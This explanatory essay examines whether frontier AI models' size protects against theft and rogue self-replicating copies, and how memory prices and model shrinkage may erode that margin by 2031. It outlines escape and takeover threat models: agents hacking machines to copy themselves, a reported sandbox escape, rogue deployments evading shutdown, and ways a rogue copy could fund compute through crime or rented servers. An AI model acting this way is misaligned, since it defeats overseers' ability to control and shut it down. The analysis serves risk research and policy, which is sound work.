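# The size of frontier AI models as a safety margin, and whether hardware trends will erode it by 2031

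## What the size of a frontier model protects against

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. In December 2026, these models are so large that they run on racks of specialised chips in data centres, and users reach them over the internet. Their size works as a safety margin because a model too large for any ordinary computer is hard to steal and cannot easily copy itself elsewhere, and wherever it runs, an operator can switch it off. Nobody planned this protection, and it may not last, because home computers may gain memory and developers keep fitting the same ability into smaller models. Whether it survives until December 2031 depends on how wide the gap between frontier models and home computers is now, and on which dangers are considered.

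### Parameters, weights and memory

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths whenever the network makes a mistake, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting numbers are the model's parameters, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The file that holds them is called the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the training data or the company that made it. Some developers put their models' weights online for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models.

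Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The model generates one token at a time, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and for each token the chip has to read from memory every parameter used to compute it. Accelerators are chips built for AI arithmetic, most commonly graphics processors (GPUs). They calculate so fast that the speed of a single copy of a model is usually limited by memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes the chip can read per second.

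This is why a model has to fit in fast memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of its own memory, which it reads at about 1,800 GB a second. If a model is too big for the card, part of it has to sit in the computer's ordinary memory, and the link to that memory carries only 32 to 64 GB a second. In *Silicon Showdown*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) measured a speed loss of more than 90% in models split this way.

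The memory a model needs follows from a short formula:

memory in bytes = (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8) + working memory

The 8 is the number of bits in a byte. Working memory stores intermediate results for the text being processed, so that the chip doesn't have to recompute them for every token. It grows with the length of the text and the number of users. For one user and a short text, it is small compared with the weights. The figures below leave it out, so they slightly overstate what small devices can run.

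The number of bits per parameter is a choice. Training commonly uses 16. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, and going from 16 to 4 cuts the weights to a quarter of their size with a modest loss of quality. Going much lower seriously degrades the model. Javat and Kazakov ran into the memory limit with Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. By the formula, it needs 35 GB at 4 bits, 3 GB more than the gaming card holds. The card's owner can reduce the model to about 3 bits, which lowers its quality, or keep part of it off the card, which makes it very slow.

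Mixture-of-experts models, a popular design, use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces the time a device spends reading parameters, but the device must still store all of them because the next token may use different ones.

### How wide the gap is

The laboratories do not publish the sizes of their best models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, a news report for Fortune, gives the press estimate: some frontier models may have upwards of 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, that makes

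5,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2,500,000,000,000 bytes, or 2,500 GB.

This is about 78 times the memory of the 32 GB gaming card, 20 times that of a 128 GB desktop and 156 times that of a 16 GB laptop. A data-centre server with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators has roughly 1,500 GB of fast memory, so two such servers would hold the model.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives some indication of how reliable the 5 trillion figure is. It estimates the sizes of closed models from their answers to questions about obscure facts. The method assumes that a model must store such facts, for example the founding year of a minor museum, because it cannot work them out by reasoning. Earlier research estimated that such networks can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter. Li put up to 1,400 questions to 93 open-weight models of known size, fitted a line relating their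 scores to their sizes, and used it to estimate the closed models' sizes. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, and the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was about 3.5 trillion, with a range from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The largest model used to fit the line was DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimates for the biggest closed models are extrapolations.

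These estimates are also unstable. An earlier version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran that analysis and found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, which inflated small models' scores, and that about a tenth of the questions had ambiguous or wrong answers. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion and put Claude Opus 4.7 at about 1.1 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence take the change as evidence that the method depends too much on small choices, and they do not present the corrected figures as the true sizes. Li's current figures use yet another scoring rule. Five trillion is a usable round number, but it could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

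Weights at 4 bits, as a multiple of each device's memory:

| Assumed size of the model | Weights | 16 GB laptop | 32 GB gaming card | 128 GB desktop | 512 GB Apple machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion (Benjamin and Lawrence, GPT-5.5) | 750 GB | 47 | 23 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3.5 trillion (Li, Claude Fable 5) | 1,750 GB | 109 | 55 | 14 | 3.4 |
| 5 trillion (Nolan, press estimate) | 2,500 GB | 156 | 78 | 20 | 4.9 |
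| 15.1 trillion (Li, top of the range for GPT-5.5) | 7,550 GB | 472 | 236 | 59 | 15 |

The graphics processor in Apple's chips can use all of the computer's main memory, which Javat and Kazakov put at 512 GB in the largest configuration. For such a machine the gap is about fivefold, and if the lowest estimate in the table were right, two of them together could hold GPT-5.5. Few households own one, but a private buyer could get one. The 78-fold gap is for a very good gaming computer, which is far from the best machine available to such a buyer.

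Devices can also pool their memory. Nolan describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers split a version of Gemma 4, a Google open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes with 4 GB each. The model ran, but slowly. A model with 5 trillion parameters would need at least 625 of those boxes for memory alone.

The margin has not always been this wide. *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, guesses that GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models of 2024, had about 200 billion parameters and its rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. It warns that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. At 200 billion parameters, GPT-4o would need 100 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, about four times the 24 GB on that year's top gaming card. On these rough numbers, the gap grew from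 fourfold to 78-fold in two years, because the leading models grew and the memory on gaming cards hardly did.

### What the size makes difficult

One protection is that the weights are slow to move. To copy the model out, a person or the model itself has to send 2,500 GB through a network that the company can monitor and throttle. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a test by Palisade Research in which AI agents broke into deliberately vulnerable machines and copied a model onto them. That model's weights were about 119 GB, one twenty-first the size of the frontier model's. Cybersecurity experts told Live Science that moving even hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

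The other protection is that few places can run the model. A thief who has the whole file still needs a pair of data-centre servers or something equivalent, and the owner of the building that houses them can cut the power. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that self-copying was not currently feasible for something as powerful as Mythos, an Anthropic frontier model, because of the resources it would take. But as Nolan points out, no company controls where small open-weight models run, so they have no central off switch.

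Either protection can fail while the other still works. When a developer publishes the weights of a very large model, nobody needs to steal them, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can recall the model. Running it still takes a lot of hardware. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, needs 800 GB of memory at 4 bits, as much as 25 gaming cards have. Hardware owners can shut a model down only if they know it is running, and a stolen model on servers rented under a false name may look like any other customer's work until somebody checks.

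### Rogue copies and misbehaving agents

A rogue copy is a copy of a model that runs without the permission or control of any responsible operator. One might arise when someone steals a model's weights, when a model copies its own weights to an outside machine, or when someone downloads an open-weight model and lets it run unsupervised. The term is narrower than loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A single rogue copy on a computer that the police can find and seize does not meet that definition, but thousands of copies in unknown places might.

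A model's size does not protect against an agent that misbehaves on its maker's own servers, since the weights and the accelerators are already there. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models independently, has studied the risk of "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, meaning sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave its staff access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents of that time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), these agents could not have kept a large rogue deployment hidden from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a determined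 effort to shut it down. METR expected the situation to worsen within months.

In such a case, the company has possession of the machines, so it can search them and, as a last resort, turn them off. If a rogue copy is running outside the company, someone must first find the computers and then persuade or compel their owners to act. Because the model is so large, there are few places to search.

### Today's best model, or the best model of the day

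People who ask when frontier AI will run on home hardware (phones, laptops, gaming computers, small AI desktops, smart appliances) may mean a model as able as the best of December 2026, or the best model that exists at the time. Home hardware could well run the first in a few years and never run the second.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the reason. Their subject is the cost of training models, not the devices that run them, but the logic carries over. A developer spends *i* dollars. The hardware of the day, *f*ₕ, turns the dollars into a number of calculations, and the training methods of the day, *f*ₐ, turn the calculations into performance *p*:

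*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time. The spending needed to reach a given performance therefore falls, so ever smaller actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance achievable on a given budget also rises, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders benefit from this too, so they stay ahead, and they extend their lead if they also raise their budgets.

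The same reasoning applies to home hardware, with the price of a device in place of the training budget. If memory gets cheaper, the same money buys more of it. The same amount of memory also holds a more able model as developers learn to do more with fewer parameters, for instance by distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on a stronger model's outputs. Together, these changes should eventually bring today's level of ability to home hardware. The lag is the time between a frontier model reaching an ability and a model on home hardware matching it. For the best model of the day to run at home, the lag would have to shrink to zero, but data centres also benefit from cheaper memory and better methods.

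In one respect, abilities spread to home devices faster than Pilz and colleagues' model of training would suggest, because households do not need to train anything. Once a developer publishes a trained model's weights, anyone with enough memory can run it the same day.

The leaders' advantage is permanent except on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that bigger budgets brought almost no useful improvement. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller actors to catch up in such fields. On a task with a ceiling, a home model can be as good as the best models of its day, even if it is far behind them in general.

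Which of the two dates matters depends on the danger. If the danger is a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, what matters is when home hardware can run a model with that ability, however far ahead the frontier has moved by then. The *International AI Safety Report* records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out this ability. Better models in data centres may be of little help to the victims. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for an agent that a somewhat weaker model designed.

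In software attacks, a defender with a stronger model and more computing power can find and repair flaws before an attacker with a weaker model finds them. Protection therefore depends on the gap between the home model and the best model of the day, and on how quickly people install the repairs. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

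A rogue copy spreading through household devices has to break in and then survive. Breaking into a badly secured TV box takes a fixed amount of skill, and a much stronger model in a data centre makes the box safer only if somebody uses it to fix the box. Surviving for months is a contest against security teams that hunt for the copies with much stronger models. A long lag helps those teams, but it will not prevent the first outbreak if the devices are easy enough to enter.

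## Three views on how long the protection lasts

Researchers disagree about how long the size of frontier models will protect people. Some expect small models on home hardware to become dangerous within a few years. Others expect the best models to stay in data centres and think a copy anywhere else would soon fail. A third group thinks size is the wrong safeguard to rely on. Some in this group argue that a rogue copy could rent the computers it needs, while others argue that abilities will spread anyway and that the time defenders have to prepare is what matters.

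### The protection is short-lived

Much AI policy assumes that dangerous models need large computers. The EU's AI Act, for example, singles out models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and US export rules restrict the most powerful accelerators. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls this the "Big Compute" paradigm and expects smaller, decentralised open models to undermine it, since people can modify them easily and train them without anyone noticing. Applied to rogue copies, the argument runs as follows:

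1. An ability that first appears in a frontier model turns up soon afterwards in a model small enough for home hardware.
2. Somebody publishes the weights of the smaller model, and nobody can recall them.
3. Getting into badly defended machines and staying there takes a fixed level of ability, which small models will reach before December 2031 (disputed).
4. Copies on private devices have no common operator, so somebody has to find and disable each one.

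Therefore copies that nobody can switch off will become possible within the period.

There is good evidence that small models improve quickly, even when the hardware doesn't change. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Between those dates, the best open-weight model it could run rose from 10 to 47 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but the scale doesn't support that claim, since a score of 47 does not mean 4.7 times the intelligence of a score of 10. The 2026 model also fits in memory only after heavy quantisation, with many of its parameters at about 2 bits, which usually lowers quality. Even with these caveats, the laptop can now run a far better model than it could in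 2024.

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, reports a similar trend among more than 5,000 open-weight models. The model size needed to average 35% across six standard tests fell about tenfold in a year. Epoch AI estimates that models that can run on a top gaming card lag the frontier by 6 to 12 months. Both warn that developers may tune small models to the tests, so the lag on real work could be longer.

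Puri, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, also estimated how much hardware an attacker needs. Puri broke past campaigns of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and faked images into the texts, pictures and recordings that a model would have to produce. Puri then measured the computing needed for each piece on a V100, an older Nvidia accelerator, and varied the assumptions about model size and output length. Most of the campaigns could run on one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra chip, and the US export rules covered neither. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would provide more computing than even the high estimates for every campaign. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures needed more computing than the campaigns did, so a legal limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop that work.

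These results apply mainly to misuse, because a person directs each campaign. Puri also assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are capable enough for the task, and concedes that nobody has fully proved this.

The main evidence on copies that spread without supervision is the Palisade Research test, in which small open-weight models broke into easy targets and installed working copies of themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that there is "no single off switch" once an agent has left the machines on which it started. It also concludes that copying is much faster than detection, since making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes and companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder.

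Air and colleagues point out that criminals and state-backed hackers already use self-spreading malware and have reasons to add AI to it, so none of this requires a model that sets out to escape. Refusals would not stop them, because anyone with the weights can remove a model's safety training with some further training. A frontier model's size would hinder its escape, but the model might get around this by distilling its abilities into a smaller model or using an open-weight model in place of its own weights.

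*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this could end, with a population of agents that keeps itself running after its original task is over. Nobody would have the authority to shut it down across all the networks involved, though outsiders might still hold the organisation that first deployed the agents responsible. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), such a population would need to earn money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when security measures change. The paper predicts that the remaining technical barriers will fall within a few generations of models.

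People who think the protection will last longer can accept nearly all of the evidence about shrinking models. But they deny that a model small enough for a home computer will be able to do everything on that list, for months, while people are trying to stop it.

### The protection largely holds

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, escape is harder than any single test suggests because an AI system would have to combine several abilities, in sequence and over long periods, in real environments. In the laboratory, models that showed early signs of these abilities usually failed in basic ways or were caught. The report judged in February 2026 that systems at the time could not combine the abilities in this way. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a June study of how to spot a loss of control from public information, likewise concluded that agents could not yet replicate fully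 autonomously with publicly available techniques. However, it relied on a 2025 assessment by the UK AI Security Institute, and it expected agents to overcome this limit soon.

The case for a lasting margin therefore cannot rest on what models failed to do in 2025. It has to be an argument about the next five years:

1. The most capable models will go on needing data-centre hardware.
2. Few home devices will run even a mid-sized model at a useful speed.
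3. A copy outside a data centre must find such devices, break into them, stay hidden and cover any costs, while defenders use stronger models against it.
4. No model small enough for those devices will manage all of this for long (disputed).

Rogue copies on home hardware will therefore be rare and short-lived, and the most dangerous models will stay where an operator can turn them off.

In *AI Replication* (October 2024), the security specialist Chris Rohlf examines what such a copy would have to obtain. He is sceptical of AI doom but grants, for the sake of argument, that a future model might reason that spare copies protect its work against hardware failures. It would then need processors, memory and storage. Ordinary computers might not do, because large language models run on particular kinds of GPU. Rohlf considers three ways of getting this hardware.

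One way an agent could earn money is through honest work, such as writing, programming, or collecting bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws. A single transaction might bring in only pennies, but software can work around the clock, and a good bounty can pay tens of thousands of dollars. Rohlf thinks this income would cover the cost of running a model, though probably not of training a new one.

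Crime pays better. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, and North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts in 2022 at $600 million to $1 billion. Crime also attracts police and security researchers. The threat of arrest restrains some human criminals but would have little effect on a program.

The agent could also break into other people's computers and pay nothing. Rohlf looks to the history of worms, programs that enter a computer through a flaw, copy themselves and move on to the next. Early worms reached more than a tenth of the machines on the internet within hours. They became rarer in the 2010s because software makers made flaws harder to exploit and repaired them faster, defenders learned to cut off outbreaks as they happened, and the machines on the internet became less alike. Spies and criminals also learned that a good flaw is worth more if they use it quietly.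 Rohlf adds that worms are still possible, as WannaCry and NotPetya showed.

Rohlf concluded that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. Rohlf based this on the claims that, in 2024, no model could reliably find and exploit flaws or reason well enough to build up an income for itself, and that agents could not study distant systems closely enough to attack them. The conclusion also rested on the claims that properly built sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies run agents, would hold, and that AI would help defenders a great deal and attackers only slightly.

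The claim about exploiting flaws no longer stands. The Palisade test contradicts it for easy targets, and Air and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped from a sandbox. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison describes a case outside the laboratory in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, discovered that autonomous agents of unknown origin had broken in. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and that it had been running a hacking test, ExploitGym, on an unreleased model.

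That incident also weakens what Rohlf wrote about distant systems, since Hugging Face was a working company with security staff. Rohlf called sandboxes safe when engineers build them correctly, and named escape from a sandbox as the more tangible near-term concern. A failed sandbox at a leading laboratory does not refute that statement, but it makes correct construction look less dependable than the essay implied. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) counts breaking in and breaking out among the things that have already happened. Full escape was still hypothetical in October 2026.

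Rohlf's claim that defenders gain more than attackers remains unsettled, and the Hugging Face case complicates it. According to Willison, the investigators first tried stronger hosted models, but the safeguards on those models blocked their forensic work. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

Two parts of the essay have held up better. Replication still takes suitable hardware, although the smallest models in the Palisade test needed only one data-centre accelerator and were small enough, by Epoch AI's definition, to run on a top gaming card. Also, no agent in these cases supported itself for months. Air and colleagues say that their targets had a single simple flaw and no defensive layers, and that their agents knew the target's address from the start. They think the likely bottleneck in the real world is finding reachable, vulnerable servers with enough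 GPU memory, but they did not test this.

A short calculation shows why that bottleneck matters. Copies multiply under the same condition as an infection, which is that each one must produce more than one successor before somebody removes it:

*R* = attempts per day × share of attempts that succeed × days a copy survives

If *R* stays below 1, the population dies out. Suppose a copy survives for 10 days, the median time a company takes to detect an intruder, and makes one attempt every hour. That gives it 240 attempts, so a success rate of 0.5% is enough for the population to grow. If it finds only one suitable machine a day, it needs a success rate above 10%. If it finds one every two weeks, the population shrinks even when every attempt succeeds.

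People who expect the margin to last are assuming that suitable machines will stay scarce. They can also argue that a rogue copy would have to compete with human criminals who have stronger models and want the same machines, and with freelancers who have better models and bid for the same work. Their view becomes less plausible if gaming computers and household devices become good enough to host a capable model, because a rogue copy could then break into those devices and run on them.

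### Size is the wrong thing to rely on

Both of these arguments assume that a rogue copy needs home hardware, but it may not. Running a large model is expensive, but a copy might be able to earn or steal the money, or take over somebody's cloud account. If it can, and if cloud companies cannot reliably tell it from an ordinary customer, then it can run in a data centre, and the price of gaming cards hardly matters. Opponents dispute the premise about cloud companies, replying that a rented server is where an operator can find the copy and stop it.

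At these prices, a copy of a very large model could not cover its hardware rental with odd jobs, but it could with the proceeds of a successful crime. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, a common data-centre accelerator, or $2.50 to $4 for each. A model with 5 trillion parameters needs about 16 newer, more expensive accelerators. If each rents for double the H100 price, one running copy would cost $80 to $128 an hour, or about $0.7 million to $1.1 million a year. A single ransomware payment of $5 million, the average that Rohlf gives, would cover roughly four to seven years. A small model on one older accelerator costs $1 to $2 an hour, so the larger model's rent is some 60 to 80 times higher. A good bug bounty could pay for a year or more of running the small model.

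METR named this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). According to Air and colleagues' summary, the paper treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Its authors disagreed over whether such agents would reach a dangerous scale, which is a harder question than whether a few could survive.

*Signals in the Noise* points out that an agent, unlike a human criminal, becomes more capable as it gains computing power, which could help it gain still more. Copies could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells with different accounts and methods, so that the discovery of one would not expose the rest. Governments have found hacker groups and insurgencies with that structure very hard to eliminate. However, rogue copies would have to outbid companies, and perhaps governments, for the same accelerators. A few rented servers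 may go unnoticed, but thousands would be harder to explain, and sellers would probably check their buyers more carefully after a serious incident. A small population of copies that lasts for years seems more likely than one that grows to rival a large company.

Finding the copy might not be enough to get it shut down either. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the electricity at short notice to a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even if the power were cut, backup generators could keep the machines running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed. These findings matter when the owner is unwilling or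 unsure, or does not know which machines to turn off.

Other critics of relying on size expect dangerous abilities to spread. They see the useful protection as the time between an ability's first appearance and its widespread availability. They assume that this time will be long enough, that defenders will use it, and that a defence against the ability exists. Opponents say no defence exists against some dangers, above all biological weapons.

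Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of an ability and its spread to malicious or careless users the critical period. They derive it from the access effect, which lets developers with smaller budgets reach a given performance, and the performance effect, which keeps the biggest spenders ahead. Their example compares a large AI company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large company is the first to train a model with a dangerous ability. The firm can afford to train one with the same ability some time later, and the individual later still. By then the large company has developed further abilities, which may be more dangerous.

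Their figures allow a rough estimate of its length. The computing that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. For image recognition, the computing needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. Together, these cut the cost of a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. If that rate holds, then

critical period in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(3.6)

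GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. A firm with $1 million would reach the same performance after about 3.6 years, and a person with $10,000 after about 7.2 years. The wait grows with the logarithm of the required price drop, so the person, with a hundredth of the firm's budget, waits only twice as long. The rate comes partly from image recognition, but it is close to the one language-model example that Pilz and colleagues give. The company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price after two years, which is a factor of 3.2 a year.

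This estimate is far too long for home hardware, because households can download a trained model instead of training one. Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months is more relevant, and it leaves defenders much less time.

Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, want developers to warn governments as soon as they find a dangerous ability, and to supply defensive tools before it spreads. They also say it may be rational for governments to "buy time", for instance by limiting irresponsible actors' access to computing. On this view, a model's size still offers some protection, because everyone else has longer to prepare while few people can run it.

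Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls such intervals "adaptation buffers". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that making good use of them is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop AI abilities from spreading. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who gets an ability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They would put more effort into reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread to a given extent.

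Nuclear non-proliferation shows what preventing the spread of AI capabilities would require. It has involved an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay describes non-proliferation as at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Data-centre accelerators are the nearest equivalent for AI, but they stop being a bottleneck for any capability that a model running on a home computer can provide.

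Encryption may be the closer precedent. Researchers published the RSA method in the late 1970s, but most people did not own a computer that could run it comfortably until the early 1990s. By the end of that decade, government attempts to contain strong encryption had largely failed. Its spread did little harm because encryption mainly protects its users. A tool that mainly helps attackers could have spread the same way and done more harm.

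Pilz and colleagues concede much of this objection. They say governments may have to restrict the spread of an ability after all if it strongly favours attackers. They also say that defence with stronger models works only if people can control those models, which bears directly on rogue copies. If the best models are hard to control, careful developers may hold them back, which narrows their lead, while less careful groups become able to build them too. Even a trustworthy defensive model may need legal permission to enter private networks and act there without waiting for a human.

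### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to six questions of fact:

1. Will memory and accelerators get cheaper for home buyers? If they do not, dangerous abilities can reach home hardware only through smaller models.
2. How fast does a given ability fit into a smaller model? A tenfold reduction every year would soon make up for hardware that stands still, but a reduction that exists mainly on tests would not.
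3. How far do models on home hardware trail the best ones in real work? The answer sets both the head start that defenders have and the time left for adaptation.
4. How fast do large models run on home devices? A model that fits but takes minutes to write a sentence is of little use for breaking into anything.
5. What can self-copying models do against real defences? Success against easy laboratory targets leaves open whether they can find suitable machines, stay hidden and pay their way.
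6. Can companies keep weights inside data centres, and can anyone find and shut down the copies that get out? If rogue copies can rent servers unnoticed, this matters more than anything that happens to home hardware.

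## Whether memory and accelerators will get cheaper for home buyers

For about sixty years, memory got cheaper almost every year. But between September 2025 and September 2026, the price of a common kit of computer memory rose more than fivefold. The two largest makers expect the shortage to last until at least 2028, and one of them thinks it could last through 2030. Many home computers in use in December 2031 will therefore have reached the market while memory was expensive.

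### The long-run trends

Computing power has become cheaper faster than memory has. Epoch AI compared 470 graphics processors from 2006 to 2021 and found that the calculations per second a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years. A newer Epoch AI series gives a doubling time of 1.7 years for data-centre accelerators between 2023 and 2025. Nearly all of that gain came from new chips, since the price of Nvidia's existing H100 fell only from $30,000 to $26,000 in that period. New chips also cost more each, and Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, though it is roughly 200 times as fast. That is good value for a company filling a data centre, but it does little for a household with $1,000 to spend.

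A household that wants to run a large model at home will run out of memory before computing power. Bergal (2020) found that the price per gigabyte of DRAM, the type of memory in computers, phones and graphics cards, halved about every 1.5 years from 1957 to 2020. After 2010 it fell more slowly, by 15% a year (a halving every 4.2 years) in one dataset and 12% a year in another.

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, found a slightly faster price decline just before the shortage. A gigabyte of ordinary memory cost 0.54 times as much in 2025 as in 2022, so its price was halving about every 3.4 years. They also give slowing growth in chip capacity as a reason to expect slow progress. The capacity of a single memory chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but quadrupling from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014 will take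 more than ten. The price per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM in data-centre accelerators, rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, expect the price of ordinary memory to start falling again after the shortage and HBM to stay expensive.

The memory on graphics cards has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts the doubling time at 3.04 years for graphics processors in general and 4 years for the accelerators that AI researchers use. Nvidia's launch specifications and list prices for its top gaming cards, leaving out the Titan line, look like this:

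| Card | Launch | Memory | US launch price | Memory per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 980 Ti | June 2015 | 6 GB | $649 | 9 GB |
| GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | 11 GB | $699 | 16 GB |
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | 11 GB | $999 | 11 GB |
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 24 GB | $1,499 | 16 GB |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 24 GB | $1,599 | 15 GB |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 32 GB | $1,999 | 16 GB |

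Memory on top gaming cards doubled every four years on average over the whole period, but at the pace since 2020 it would take about ten years to double. The cards had more memory in 2025 than in 2017 because buyers paid more for them, and a dollar bought no more memory than before, without adjusting for inflation.

Memory chips got cheaper in those years, so their price cannot be the whole explanation. Nvidia sells cards with more memory to businesses at much higher prices, and a gaming card with 96 GB would compete with them. Nvidia therefore has a reason to limit the memory on gaming cards even when the chips are cheap.

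### Why memory prices rose

*The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All* (Geerling, 2025) reports that a 64 GB memory kit that the engineer and blogger Jeff Geerling bought for $209 in 2025 cost $650 by December of that year. The average price of a faster type of 64 GB kit rose from $240 in September 2025 to between $1,300 and $1,400 a year later, according to *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026). Holding the weights of a model with 5 trillion parameters at 4 bits would take about 40 of these faster kits, more than any home computer has room for. They would have cost about $9,400 at the old price and cost more than $50,000 at the new one. The price of memory per unit is back where it was in 2007 (TechSpot, 2026).

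Memory prices have risen sharply, while the amount of memory sold has grown little. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports figures from Counterpoint, a market research firm. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was almost $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments measured in bits were up only about 4%. This implies that the average price was about four and a half times what it was a year earlier. It reached $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. Counterpoint puts the price before the surge at 20 to 30 cents per gigabit.

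Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* by CSIS, a Washington policy institute. All three have moved production towards AI customers, and CSIS cites a projection that data centres would take roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, cites reports from October 2025 that OpenAI alone planned to take up to 40% of global DRAM.

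Data-centre owners can outbid the makers of home devices because memory makes up a smaller share of the price of what they sell. At $1.90 per gigabit, the 8 GB in a modest phone costs about $120, up from $13 to $19 before the surge. The market research firm IDC expects the average phone to sell for $581 in 2026, so memory would take up about a fifth of the price. A phone maker has to charge more or put in less memory. A cloud company that rents out a $30,000 accelerator can absorb a few hundred dollars more per chip, and it loses far more if the accelerator sits idle for lack of memory.

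At first this contest was mostly about HBM, which home devices do not use, but it has since spread to ordinary memory. AI agents do much of their work, such as running programs and searching files, on CPUs, which use the same kinds of memory as PCs and phones. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) describes a shift from one CPU for every four GPUs towards one for each GPU. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from ordinary memory grew even faster. In a podcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers. After a backlash, he said that the remark had been taken out of context.

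Burke and colleagues found that memory makers now sign contracts of three to five years and aim to commit 50 to 70% of their output to between 5 and 16 of their largest customers. In the past, households got cheap memory during industry busts, when makers had chips left over. Samsung told investors that it hopes the contracts will make its business more stable. If they do, the next bust will be milder, and memory prices will fall less for households.

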